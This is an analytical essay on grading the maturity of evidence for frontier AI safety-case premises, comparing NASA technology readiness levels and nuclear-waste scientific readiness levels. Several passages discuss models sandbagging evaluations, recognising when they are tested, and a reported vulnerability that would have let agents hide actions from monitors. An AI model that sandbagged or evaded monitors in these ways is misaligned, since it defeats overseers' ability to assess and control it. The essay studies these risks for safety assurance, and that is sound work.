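# Measuring the maturity of evidence behind AI safety arguments

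## What a safety argument rests on and what can be missing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms, aircraft and railways. AI developers and government institutes are now trying to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These arguments repeatedly depend on claims that nobody can yet support with adequate evidence.

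A premise is a claim that other claims in the argument depend on and that evidence must support. An evidence gap is the difference between the evidence a premise needs and the evidence it has. Researchers are working on these gaps, and some training runs now can't go ahead until the results are in, so it would help to know how far along the work is. Engineers, nuclear waste agencies, doctors and psychologists have scales for grading how mature a technology or a body of knowledge is. Whether any of these scales fits AI safety evidence depends first on how a safety argument works.

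### Claims, arguments and evidence

The UK government's AI Security Institute, or AISI (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), takes its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. The standard requires a valid, convincing and understandable argument that a system is safe for "a given application in a given environment". The argument therefore has to change with how a model is released, because a developer can take a model offline if it runs only on the developer's own servers but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, but someone still has to decide what risk is acceptable.

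In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say a developer must produce three things: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. The argument is easy to underrate. For example, a log showing that a model failed forty hacking exercises bears on the danger to a power grid only if the exercises resemble attacks on power grids, the testers tried hard enough to make the model succeed, and the model was not holding back.

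In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked through an example for offensive cyber capabilities. They used an inability argument, which claims that the system cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards. They chose this kind of argument because it was the simplest and the one developers mostly relied on at the time. A developer who cannot make an inability argument has to argue for control (the system cannot do harm given its safeguards) or trustworthiness (the system could do harm but consistently will not).

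The template relies mostly on two kinds of inference. Decomposition breaks a broad claim into smaller ones, and works only if together they cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, and works only if the two things are similar. For example, "the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "the model failed this set of vulnerability exercises". Goemans and colleagues record each of these conditions as a side-claim. They also record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence.

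### From the top claim to a test result

One branch of the template runs as follows, with the labels that Goemans and colleagues use.

1. O: the system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. The threshold is qualitative because, in their judgement, nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably for frontier AI.
2. C1.1: the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. Biological weapons, loss of control and other dangers get cases of their own. The side-claim is that the list of dangers is adequate and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.
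3. C2.1: conventional attacks, the kinds that defenders already know, pose no unacceptable risk. Novel attacks go down a separate branch, where the developer relies on monitoring after release, since testers may not be able to foresee them.
4. C3.1: the system cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. "Uplift" here means raising that person to the level of a higher tier of attacker, starting with a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer tests at least the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to be a serious worry elsewhere.
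5. C4.1: the system cannot lift the non-expert past the apprentice's threshold on a set of vulnerability-discovery exercises. These are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver hunts for a string hidden in a target system and software can grade the attempt. The side-claim, C4.x, is that the exercises and the threshold are good stand-ins for real attacks and real attackers.
6. C6.1: the same holds in a particular test set-up, for instance an automated run with a human overseer.
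7. C7.1: in that set-up, the system scored no higher than the apprentice baseline.

A reader can check only the last of these against a log. It supports the claims above it, and each step of that support relies on a side-claim.

Goemans and colleagues leave three of the side-claims as assumptions without evidence. C2.x, that every attack is either conventional or novel, needs no evidence because it is true by definition. The other two could be false. C5.x is the assumption that evaluators have thought of every relevant aspect of the exercises, and C8.x is the assumption that they have thought of every main reason why a test might understate a model's ability. All three look the same on the diagram, so a reader could miss that C5.x and C8.x need evidence and have none.

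### Writing the argument before the evidence exists

Goemans and colleagues produced a template, a rough argument for developers to fill in. A safety case sketch outlines such an argument for a particular system or method before all the evidence for it exists. In 2024, AISI set out a programme of sketches focused on models more advanced than any that existed then, and on risks from autonomy and loss of control.

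AISI reasoned that capability tests were enough for the models of the time, because those models lacked the abilities behind the worst risks. Much more capable models would need other arguments, and every candidate method rested on open scientific questions. AISI decided to sketch the arguments anyway, filling the gaps with assumptions about the results of future experiments. Critics can find gaps more easily in a detailed sketch than in a general argument, and a list of the missing evidence helps researchers decide what to work on. Researchers also disagree widely about whether models will try to subvert safety measures, and a sketch gives them specific claims to debate. However, the guessed details tie each sketch to one imagined system, and AISI did not expect the first sketches to earn high confidence.

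Buhl and colleagues write that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". They list several open questions, including how to quantify confidence in an argument, how far evaluations generalise, and whether testers are bringing out everything models can do. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a forum summary of expert views, the experts named methodology, basic science and technical safety as the largest gaps, and thought comprehensive cases were unlikely for at least four years.

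### Two premises

Two premises will serve as running examples.

- P1: if the model had the dangerous capability, our tests would have shown it.
- P2: a tool that reads the model's internal states would flag deceptive reasoning.

In the cyber template, P1 is closest to C7.x, the claim that the evaluators' elicitation (their effort to bring out the most a model can do) did not fall short. P1 is slightly broader and also needs C4.x, because a fully elicited model could still fail exercises that have little to do with real attacks.

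Goemans and colleagues split C7.x into two claims. The first claim is that the testers were rigorous enough. By the most demanding standard, they give the model tools and supporting software, fine-tune it on relevant data, and revise their prompts repeatedly until spurious failures disappear and more effort yields little. Independent experts then review the report and the transcripts. Even so, a nation state might have a private database of vulnerabilities and get more out of the model than the testers could. The second claim is that the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming for strategic purposes.

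How much elicitation P1 needs depends on the attacker. Limited elicitation may be enough if the concern is an unskilled individual, but a far more thorough effort is necessary if it is a government. The same test record can therefore leave a small gap in one safety case and a large gap in another. A developer can also narrow the gap by setting a more conservative threshold, so that the argument still holds if the test is somewhat inaccurate.

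P2 comes from interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally rather than what it outputs. AISI describes arguments in which developers use interpretability to detect misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and support the detector's accuracy with a red team or other evidence. Tools that read internal states are already in use at OpenAI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible concerns to automated investigators. Installing such tools, however widely, does not establish P2, which is a claim about what they would catch.

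Both premises are used to conclude that, because a test showed nothing or a tool flagged nothing, there was nothing to find. AISI points out that, in general, trusting a failed search requires positive arguments for the search itself, such as that a red team was capable and had good incentives. P1 and P2 are claims of that kind, and without them a clean result is almost worthless as evidence.

### What now depends on such premises

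In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The next month, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards success at tasks) on hold, in part to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star", and it conceded that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The commentator Zvi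 Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

On 9 November OpenAI announced *Control Room*, a system for tracking and stopping model workloads. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), researchers must now link every research workload that involves agentic inference (a model acting over many steps) to an approved safety case. Nine days later OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes, along with a demand for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before each new stage. The evidence behind a premise varies in strength, but approval is yes or no, and a reviewer can approve a safety case that still has large gaps.

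Outsiders will examine some of those gaps. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported on OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two resemble the running examples. "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion" is a negative result, and it is weak evidence unless something like P1 holds. "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable" is a broader version of P2, since a monitor might detect the reasoning in what the model writes without looking at its internal states. Apollo has a team of six for four months and promises to list the questions it could not assess. Mowshowitz objects that its access falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

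In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI judged that capabilities had advanced faster than several of the practices for managing risk, and that risks were now emerging while developers were still building the systems.

### Four things that progress can mean

Suppose a laboratory reports that it has made progress on P1. It could mean any of the following.

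1. The method is more developed. Testers have better software for running models as agents, a fine-tuning procedure that works reliably, and written guidelines that other teams can follow. This is maturity.
2. The claim is better supported. There is stronger reason than before to believe that this model, tested for this capability, would have shown it. This is confidence, and assurance specialists have several ways of stating it.
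3. More of the planned work is done. The team has completed fifteen of the twenty checks on its list.
4. The premise is no longer needed. The developer has rebuilt the argument so that nothing in it depends on P1.

These can easily differ, and the first two can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, the danger threshold is 40% of the exercises, and in spring the model solves 22%. By autumn the testers have built better supporting software, and the same model solves 37%. The method has improved, and the score is still below the threshold. But the autumn result shows that the spring test missed 15 percentage points of what the model could do, and another improvement of that size would put the model above the threshold. Confidence in P1 should fall, at least until further rounds of effort stop raising the score.

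A change in the models can have the same effect. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the frontier models of the time could sandbag. The Indian Express reported that by September 2026 OpenAI was advising developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds for blocking a run. A model has to recognise a test before it can underperform only when tested, though recognising a test is not itself sandbagging. A team could have improved its elicitation over those two years and still have less reason to believe P1 of its newest model than of its old one.

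The count of finished work is the least reliable guide of the four. If the team with fifteen of twenty checks finished discovers an unlisted cause of understated scores (a possibility that C8.x rules out by assumption) and adds ten checks to deal with it, completion drops from 75% to 50% even though the team understands its problem better.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how a safety argument can stop needing a premise. Help Net Security reported that in August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the company's risk framework, and applied its strictest controls because of that possibility. A developer who treats a model as dangerous does not need tests to prove it harmless. OpenAI's decision therefore does not depend on P1, although nobody has learned anything new about whether P1 is true.

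The argument then depends on other premises, about containment and monitoring, which have gaps too. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. They said they had not verified the fixes, so the claim that the monitors would now catch such agents has no independent support yet.

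## Technology readiness levels and their record

The best-known maturity scale, NASA's technology readiness levels (TRLs), runs from 1 to 9 and records how far engineers have developed a technology and how realistic its tests have been. NASA devised it in the 1970s because researchers and mission planners kept disagreeing about when a new technology was ready to fly. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) reports that the first version published outside the agency, in 1989, had seven levels. In 1995, NASA published a version with nine levels and a detailed description of each.

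The levels normally apply to a component, such as a new sensor, rather than to a whole spacecraft. The right-hand column below follows a hypothetical component, a laser that sends data back to Earth.

| Level | What someone must have done | The laser transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles | A physicist reports that a crystal emits an unusually stable beam |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or an application | An engineer proposes using the beam to send data |
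| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function works | The beam carries a signal across a table |
| 4 | Made the components, or a rough assembly of them (a "breadboard"), work in a laboratory | Laser, lens and electronics send data together on a bench |
| 5 | Made the components or breadboard work in a relevant environment | The same parts send data inside a cold vacuum chamber |
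| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype of the system or subsystem in a relevant environment | A prototype close to the final design works in the chamber |
| 7 | Demonstrated a system prototype in the target environment | The prototype works on a test satellite |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it by test | The unit that will fly passes all its tests |
| 9 | Operated the actual system successfully on missions | The transmitter returns data from a real mission |

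The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, did much to spread the scale. In 1999 it recommended TRLs to the Department of Defense, which made them compulsory in new procurement programmes from 2001 and still includes them in its assessment guidebook (Department of Defense, 2023). In 2007 the GAO recommended them to the Department of Energy, where using new technologies too early had caused delays and cost overruns. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme used the levels to decide which projects were eligible for funding. In *From NASA to EU*, Héder (2017) traced how the scale entered European policy and argued that it became less concrete as it moved away from space programmes.

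### What makes an environment relevant

Levels 4 and 5 can involve the same hardware, but level 4 requires it to work in a laboratory and level 5 in a relevant environment. A relevant environment reproduces the conditions of real use that might make the technology fail. For the laser transmitter, those include vacuum, extreme temperatures and radiation. The test chamber can leave out conditions that wouldn't cause a failure, such as a view of the Earth. But if radiation would destroy the electronics and the chamber leaves it out, successful tests there only support level 4, however many there are.

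Awarding level 5 requires knowing how the technology could fail. Spacecraft engineers usually know this because they understand the physics of vacuum and have decades of failures to learn from.

The middle of the scale depends on this judgement. NASA's levels 5 and 6 both involve testing in a relevant environment, first of loose parts and then of a prototype, and at level 7 the prototype is tested in space. The Department of Energy defines level 5 as a laboratory-scale system, level 6 as a pilot-scale system and level 7 as a full-scale system, all tested in a relevant environment. A waste-treatment plant can therefore reach level 7 without being tested under real operating conditions, while a NASA prototype cannot.

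NASA, which invented the scale, had trouble with the wording too. In slides on its assessment practice, NASA (2023) said it had revised its guidance because the definitions were unclear, open to different interpretations, and spread over several procedural documents. It convened a working group on the definitions in 2014, about forty years after it began using the scale, and published a best-practice guide in 2020–21.

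### A formal assessment, step by step

*Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (Frank, 2011) sets out the procedure that the US Department of Energy uses to assess technology readiness in its large construction projects, especially those costing $750 million or more. Assessors must complete their work before Critical Decision 2, when the department approves a project's scope, schedule and budget. *Technology Readiness Assessment Process Adapted to Geologic Disposal of HLW/SNF* (Sevougian and MacKinnon) summarises the steps.

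1. Pick the critical elements. The assessors break the system into parts, for instance by following a diagram of the process, and list candidates generously. They then answer two sets of five questions about each part. One set covers whether the part matters to operation, cost, schedule or safety. The other covers whether the part is new, or the project is using it in a new way. A part with at least one "yes" in each set is a critical technology element.
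2. Assign a first level. The assessors compare each element with a nine-row table like the one above.
3. Answer the detailed questions. Each level has its own list, sometimes of 30 questions or more, and subject experts start one level below the first estimate. An element earns a level only if every answer for that level is "yes".
4. Write a maturation plan. For each element below level 6, the project team describes the research and engineering that will raise it to 6 by Critical Decision 2.

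The third step does most to make the result checkable, because two assessors who disagree about whether an element is at level 4 or 5 can find the question they answer differently. The rule is also strict, since one "no" among thirty answers is enough to hold an element back. But it catches only the problems that the questions cover. The cyber template has the same weakness in C8.x, which assumes that the evaluators' list of causes of understated scores is complete.

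The level a project needs at each decision depends on how much risk the funder will accept, so it can't be derived from the definitions of the levels. The Department of Energy's guide sets level 6 for Critical Decision 2, whereas a Berkeley Lab page, *Technology Readiness Assessment*, gives a minimum of 7 for the same decision and notes that a higher level means less risk to the project.

Sevougian and MacKinnon warn against comparing competing technologies by TRL alone, because a TRL does not measure the cost, time or risk of reaching the next level. A team might move from level 3 to level 4 in a month and then take six years to reach level 5.

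### Whether the levels predict anything

If the scale works, projects that start with technology rated high on it should have less trouble later. In 1999 the GAO compared the Department of Defense with private industry and concluded that the department adopted technologies at a less mature stage, and that immature technology raised the risk to a programme.

Olechowski and colleagues cite a comparison of 62 defence programmes. Programmes whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished almost on time and on budget. In programmes with technologies below level 7, development costs grew by 32% on average, unit costs rose by 30%, and the schedule slipped by 20 months.

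The differences are large, but the comparison is observational. A programme that begins with immature technology is often attempting something harder, and it might have overrun even if its managers had waited. The comparison also divides programmes at level 7, while the Department of Defense expects only level 6 when system development begins. The late and expensive group could therefore include both programmes that met the official requirement and programmes that fell far short of it. As a result, the comparison can't show that starting at level 6 is safer than starting at level 5, or that each step up the scale brings a similar benefit.

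Olechowski and colleagues cite two further studies. One, of 37 defence weapon systems, found that guidance on technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on schedule overruns. The other, by Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and better system quality or programme performance.

These findings are compatible, because mature technology may well help a programme even if assessing it does not. Managers can learn from an assessment that a component is at level 4 and waive the requirement, or they can choose proven parts without a formal assessment. This is a reason for AI laboratories not to take credit for the assessment itself, since rating safety evidence every quarter does not improve it.

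A more basic limit on using these studies in a safety case is that they measure delay, cost, quality and programme performance, but not how often technologies rated 8 or 9 later caused accidents. The finding that a high level predicts on-time delivery is almost no help to an evaluator who wants to know whether it predicts safety.

Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020), in *Technology readiness levels*, asked users of the scale what problems they had with it. They interviewed 19 people at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and identified 15 challenges, then had practitioners rank them in a survey. Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*, had already reported a survey of this kind in detail. They invited about 5,370 members of a systems engineering society and also posted the link in online groups. They received 190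 responses, of which 167 were usable, and 113 people completed the ranking.

Each of those 113 people saw fifteen sets of five challenges and picked the most and least critical in every set. Each challenge appeared five times, so its average score could run from −5 (always the least critical) to +5 (always the most). The top four all concerned whole systems:

- integrating a component with the rest of the system (1.83)
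- the maturity of the interfaces between components (1.47)
- changes to a proven system or to its environment (1.30)
- the lack of an overall measure of system maturity (0.88).

The subjectivity of the ratings scored only 0.15, but respondents were split, picking it as most critical 123 times and as least critical 106 times.

The respondents were a small, self-selected group. Even if every response came from an invited member, the response rate was under 4%, and 61% of the usable responses came from aerospace or defence. The scores are also relative, so a low score for subjectivity means that respondents found other problems worse. It doesn't show that two assessors would give the same component the same level. The survey also didn't test whether the levels predict anything.

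AI developers constantly face the third item on the list. A spacecraft component can stay the same for years after it reaches level 9, but an evaluation method has to work on each new model. The ordinary scale has no clear procedure for deciding how much of the old rating still applies.

### A version for machine learning

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, tried to deal with changes like these. They thought that NASA's full process was excessive for most software, but also that machine learning teams rushed from a trained model to a product. Their scale begins at level 0, where researchers have only ideas and mathematics. The team experiments on sample data at level 1, moves to simulated settings at level 2 and writes sturdier prototype code at level 3. Level 4 requires real data from a possible application. At level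 5 the work passes from researchers to a product team, which brings the code to product standard at level 6 and integrates it with existing systems at level 7. Level 8 is testing of the system in its final form, and level 9 is deployment with continuous monitoring.

A project must pass a review to leave each level, and the reviewers change as the stakes rise. At level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research team. Fellow researchers review level 1, and engineers from outside the research group join at level 3. The level 6 review has to cover legal compliance. By level 8, representatives of everyone with a stake in the system go through every requirement and the evidence that the system meets it. The level 9 review recurs regularly for as long as the system is in use.

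The team also keeps a summary card, which follows the technology from level to level. Lavin and colleagues give the example of a level 4 tool that helps specialists examine images of brain tissue. Its card lists an accuracy above 0.97 on the five main brain cancers. It also lists that the training images and the images in use must come from exactly the same sensor, that a different image source means retraining the whole model, that a human expert must take part, and that nobody has validated the tool for other diseases. Anyone who sees only "level 4, 97% accurate" will miss these conditions, several of which would be side-claims in a safety case.

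The biggest difference from NASA's scale is that Lavin and colleagues plan for "switchbacks", in which a technology returns to a lower level. After level 2, for example, part of a project may go forward to a prototype while another part goes back for more research. At level 9, if developers change any component of the deployed system, the work must go back to level 7 or earlier.

That last rule would be demanding for frontier AI. A new model is about as large a component change as a developer can make, so every release would require a new review of the evaluation methods built around the old model. The model also changes continually during reinforcement learning, so a developer would have to decide how much change requires a review. That strictness may be right for P1, because a model's ability to recognise or undermine a test can change during the same training.

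Lavin and colleagues published their framework in *Nature Communications* in 2022. They describe the approach as "proven" and support this with case histories from their own experience, in areas such as medical imaging and particle physics. Case histories can show that a team is able to follow the process, but finding out whether it prevents failures would require comparing similar projects that did and did not use it.

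### Readiness depends on how much the technology claims to do

The brain-tissue tool is at level 4 for recognising five cancers in images from one kind of sensor. If its makers described the same software as a tool for diagnosing cancer from any tissue sample, it would be closer to level 2 or 3, because they would have only a concept and some encouraging results on one organ.

Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo built a method on this observation in *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels* (2021). They rated each AI technology at several layers of generality and plotted TRL against generality. Narrow versions of a technology tended to reach high TRLs, while more general versions stayed lower. Some of the individual ratings will be out of date, because general-purpose language models have since come into wide use. The charts are still more useful than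 a single rating for "speech recognition" or "driving", because the assessor has to state which version of the task each rating covers.

A laboratory can exploit this by reporting a level without its scope. "Our elicitation method is at level 7" might mean that the method works on one family of hacking exercises, with one set of tools, on models that don't try to hide anything. If the safety case needs the method to work on a model that might be sandbagging, the reported level applies to an easier claim than the one the safety case needs. Narrowing the claim is legitimate if the developer also narrows the premise in the safety case.

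### Where the wording fails for P1 and P2

P1 is the premise that our tests would have shown a dangerous capability. The closest thing to a technology here is the elicitation method, and the first four levels of the scale fit it well. Researchers notice that better tools and prompts raise a model's score (level 1). They propose a systematic procedure (level 2), show that its main step recovers ability that simpler prompts had missed (level 3), and run the whole procedure on a model in the laboratory (level 4). People who disagree about AI risk could probably agree on whether a team had reached each of these levels.

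The difficulty starts at level 5, because a relevant environment for P1 has to contain whatever could make the test miss a capability. Testers can vary familiar causes, such as poor software around the model or too few attempts. Sandbagging is harder to cover because, although testers could train a model to hide an ability and see whether their method recovers it, they would then need a reason to think that a model that learned to hide abilities on its own would do so in a similar way. Unlike a transmitter in a vacuum, a model may also recognise the test and behave differently because of it. The environment is then no longer relevant, even if the testers copied every technical detail of real use.

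The top of the scale has a different problem, which is that developers may not be able to tell whether an elicitation method has worked. Level 9 is based on successful missions, and engineers know when a transmitter fails on a mission because it goes silent. An elicitation method that misses a capability produces a low score, just as it would if the model lacked the capability. A developer could use the method on fifty models and get fifty reassuring results without knowing how many were correct. Serious misuse after release might expose an error, but the absence of misuse is only weak evidence that a result was correct, since perhaps nobody with the necessary skill has tried. Without an independent way to learn the true answer, a developer can confirm that the method ran and produced a score, but not that the score was right.

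The lower levels also make sense for P2, the premise that a tool reading the model's internal states would flag deception. A research team could reach level 4 with a detector that separates honest answers from lies the team instructed a model to tell. To reach level 5, the team would need to test the detector on the kind of deception the safety case is about, and know independently when that deception happened. An instructed lie may leave different traces inside the model than deception in pursuit of the model's own aims. P2 assumes that the detector would catch the latter, so a test on instructed lies can't establish P2. Such a test also falls short because "deceptive reasoning" covers far more than any one set of instructed lies.

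The upper levels could mislead a reader about P2. An assessor who read level 9 as "the actual system works in its real setting" might give that rating to OpenAI's activation classifiers because they run reliably and send their alerts to the right place. They might deserve it as software, but the claim that they would catch deception could still rest on level 4 experiments. Citing the level 9 rating in a safety case to support P2 would confuse the maturity of the software with the maturity of the evidence for that claim.

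One fix is to rate the claim separately from the tool. Sevougian and MacKinnon proposed something similar for the rock around a nuclear waste repository, because engineers have to understand the rock rather than build it.

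## Readiness levels for knowledge: the nuclear waste precedent

A geological repository is a set of tunnels deep underground where a country plans to permanently seal its most hazardous radioactive waste. The waste containers, the clay or cement around them and the surrounding rock must all slow the escape of radioactivity. The UK has produced radioactive waste on an industrial scale since the 1940s. According to *NuClear Science* (2025), from the National Nuclear Laboratory (NNL), the most hazardous of this waste sits in ageing ponds and silos that were not designed to hold it indefinitely.

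Much of the safety case for a nuclear waste repository concerns a period that nobody can observe. Sevougian and MacKinnon put this period at a million years or more, with no human intervention after the tunnels close. Scientists might watch a container corrode in an underground laboratory for twenty years and then have to extrapolate to the rest of the period. AI developers do something similar when they extrapolate from capture-the-flag exercises to attacks on a power grid.

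In both fields, mistakes can also go unnoticed. If radioactivity from a leaking container takes 40,000 years to reach a well, the people who approved the repository will never learn that they were wrong. Evaluators who miss a dangerous capability may not find out either.

### Scientific readiness levels

In October 2020, Radioactive Waste Management, the publicly owned company then planning the UK repository, published its *Geological Disposal Science and Technology Plan 2020*. It listed more than 300 research tasks for the following ten years and reported that technology readiness levels were useful for design work but had "proven intractable" for judging the maturity of the underlying science. For example, researchers have to find out how fast water moves through granite, and there is no prototype to build and test.

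While preparing its 2014 plan, RWM considered inventing a scale or modifying the TRLs, but settled on Scientific Readiness Levels (SRLs), which NNL had developed and trademarked. RWM's head of research set out the six levels in slides on that first plan (Martin, *RWM Science & Technology Plan*, 2014). In the definitions, a "controlling process" is one that largely determines the outcome, such as the chemical reaction that sets how fast a metal corrodes.

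| Level | What the scientists know | The work at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging issue | They have little or no confidence in predictions, but can name the processes they need to understand | Identify the uncertainty |
| 2. Exploratory | They have assessed the processes that might matter, but have to assume both which ones are in control and what the detailed numbers are | Identify the controlling processes |
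| 3. Judgemental | They know the controlling processes, but need major assumptions to predict the quantities of interest | Define the research that would justify the assumptions |
| 4. Mature, needs underpinning | They understand the controlling processes well, but major elements need more research | Quantify the uncertainty |
| 5. Mature, needs support | They understand the processes well, but have yet to validate that understanding in the real environment | Validate the understanding |
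| 6. Established | They need only minor judgements to extend predictions beyond their data | Apply the understanding |

The levels mostly reflect how much of a prediction rests on assumption. At level 2 scientists assume nearly everything, and by level 6 they make small judgements about conditions just outside their data. Even the top level leaves room for judgement, whereas TRL 9 requires a record of successful missions. Allowing some judgement suits a repository, because no data set will ever cover a million years.

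A flaw in the wording could easily lead two assessors to rate the same theory one level apart. Martin's slide attaches the phrases in the right-hand column to the levels themselves, so level 5 "validates the understanding", although in the description of level 5 validation is still to come. If a theory has passed every laboratory test and is waiting for its field test, an assessor who reads the phrases as work in progress, as the table above presents them, will put it at level 5, while one who reads them as achievements will put it at level 4.

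RWM uses its ratings to prompt internal discussion, and it accepts that science does not always advance in steps. The people who need a result agree that the task is worth doing, and then one senior manager reviews every task sheet to keep the levels consistent. A single reviewer may well keep 300 ratings consistent with each other, but that doesn't show that a different reviewer would choose the same levels.

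### How much understanding a premise needs

A new technology generally has to reach a high TRL before anyone can use it. RWM does not expect every topic to reach a high SRL, because the level a topic needs depends on what the safety case uses it for. A low level can be a proper end point, provided scientists show that the quantity in question has little effect on safety and no "cliff-edges", values beyond which it suddenly starts to matter a great deal.

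Suppose the legal limit on radiation dose is 100 units and the safety assessment predicts 2. Scientists know the corrosion rate of some steel tunnel supports only to within a factor of ten. When they rerun the assessment with the fastest plausible rate, the predicted dose rises to 2.1. Further research on the steel would waste money, and the topic can stay at level 2.

But corroding steel gives off hydrogen. If the gas formed faster than it could escape, the pressure might open a path through the clay and raise the predicted dose to 150. The scientists then have to know enough about corrosion to rule out that rate, even if their best estimate is far below it. The required level of knowledge has changed even though the likely effect is the same size.

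Waste agencies find out which quantities matter by running a computer model of the whole repository many times with different inputs. Sevougian and MacKinnon describe a cycle in which developers use these runs to decide what to research next, feed the results back into the model and run it again. They list three US disposal projects that took this approach as far as licensing. The cycle can reduce uncertainty that comes from missing data, but not uncertainty that comes from chance events such as earthquakes.

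AI developers have no comparable model of how their systems could cause harm, and the top claim of the cyber template is only qualitative. A developer can still apply RWM's rule by reasoning through the argument. If a model solves 2% of the hacking exercises and the danger threshold is 40%, a test that understates its ability by a few points would not change the conclusion, so an immature elicitation method might be good enough.

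Cliff-edges make it difficult to justify stopping early on P1, the premise that tests would have shown a dangerous capability. Giving the same model a debugging tool might raise its score from 2% to 45%, and the testers won't know until they try. To stop early, they need to know how the score responds to more effort, which is a large part of what P1 claims. A waste scientist can often determine whether there is a cliff-edge from known physics and a few more simulation runs, but an evaluator has to do much of the elicitation work first.

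The rule is also open to abuse, since a developer with a level 2 result can claim that it only needed level 2. Publishing the required level before the research begins makes this harder. Where it can, RWM includes a target level on its task sheets, along with the level at the start of the task and the level it expects at the end.

### One research question from gap to closure

The other fields on a task sheet cover the knowledge gap, the reason for filling it, what the scientists need to know, the scope of the work, its output and the kinds of rock it applies to. The chart in Martin's slides links such tasks into sequences. One sequence deals with spent fuel from Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors. The knowledge gap is how this fuel would dissolve after groundwater reached it, which matters because dissolving fuel releases radioactive material. RWM planned to close the gap as follows.

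1. Scoping studies of the fuel in water containing oxygen. The level is 3 at the start and 3 at the end.
2. Studies in water without oxygen, which is closer to conditions deep underground after closure. The level rises from 3 to 4.
3. Further studies of the same fuel. The level rises from 4 to 5.
4. Validation at the actual site.

Alongside the early tasks, RWM planned experiments on SimFuel, an imitation spent fuel that is much easier to handle. These followed the same pattern, with a scoping study that stayed at level 3 and a longer study that rose to level 4.

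RWM funded the scoping studies even though it expected them to leave the rating unchanged, because a cheap preliminary study can show which expensive experiments are worth doing. A manager who counted only gains in level would cut these studies, which is a risk for any plan to reward teams for gaining levels.

The final step, validating the laboratory studies of the fuel at the disposal site, has to wait for a site and is years away. Work on how reactive metals corrode in cement could go from 5 to 6 on the same chart and then stop, with no further research planned, presumably because engineers choose the cement and can reproduce it in a laboratory, whereas the groundwater depends on the site. In *Regulatory scrutiny and engagement for geological disposal* (2025), the Environment Agency and the Office for Nuclear Regulation expected the first permit application for exploratory drilling in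 about 2028. One of the candidate areas had dropped out in June 2025.

### What the regulators asked for

In the 2016–17 edition of their annual report, *Scrutiny of RWM's work on geological disposal*, Britain's two nuclear waste regulators, the Environment Agency and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, said RWM's plan gave a good overview of its upcoming research. In the 2019–20 edition, they asked RWM to explain why each project was important to the safety case and what difference the completed projects had made. They also asked it to justify delaying or dropping any project, say when it would reconsider the delayed ones, and consider how to fund them later.

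A regulator can't answer these questions from a list of levels. If knowledge of how fuel dissolves goes from level 3 to level 4, the regulator learns that scientists understand the process better, but not whether the safety case needed that improvement.

The Environment Agency also reviewed parts of RWM's 2016 plan itself, looking for work that was urgent and important to environmental safety. It found little research on voidage (the empty space inside waste packages) or evaporites (the family of rocks that includes rock salt). An auditor who checked only the ratings would probably have missed both gaps, because a topic without a task has no rating to check. The agency found them because it started from what safety required and then looked for the research.

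RWM's October 2020 plan partly met the request. Each task sheet has a field linking the knowledge gap to a purpose such as the safety case or the repository's design, and a long appendix explains changes since the previous plan and accounts for completed tasks.

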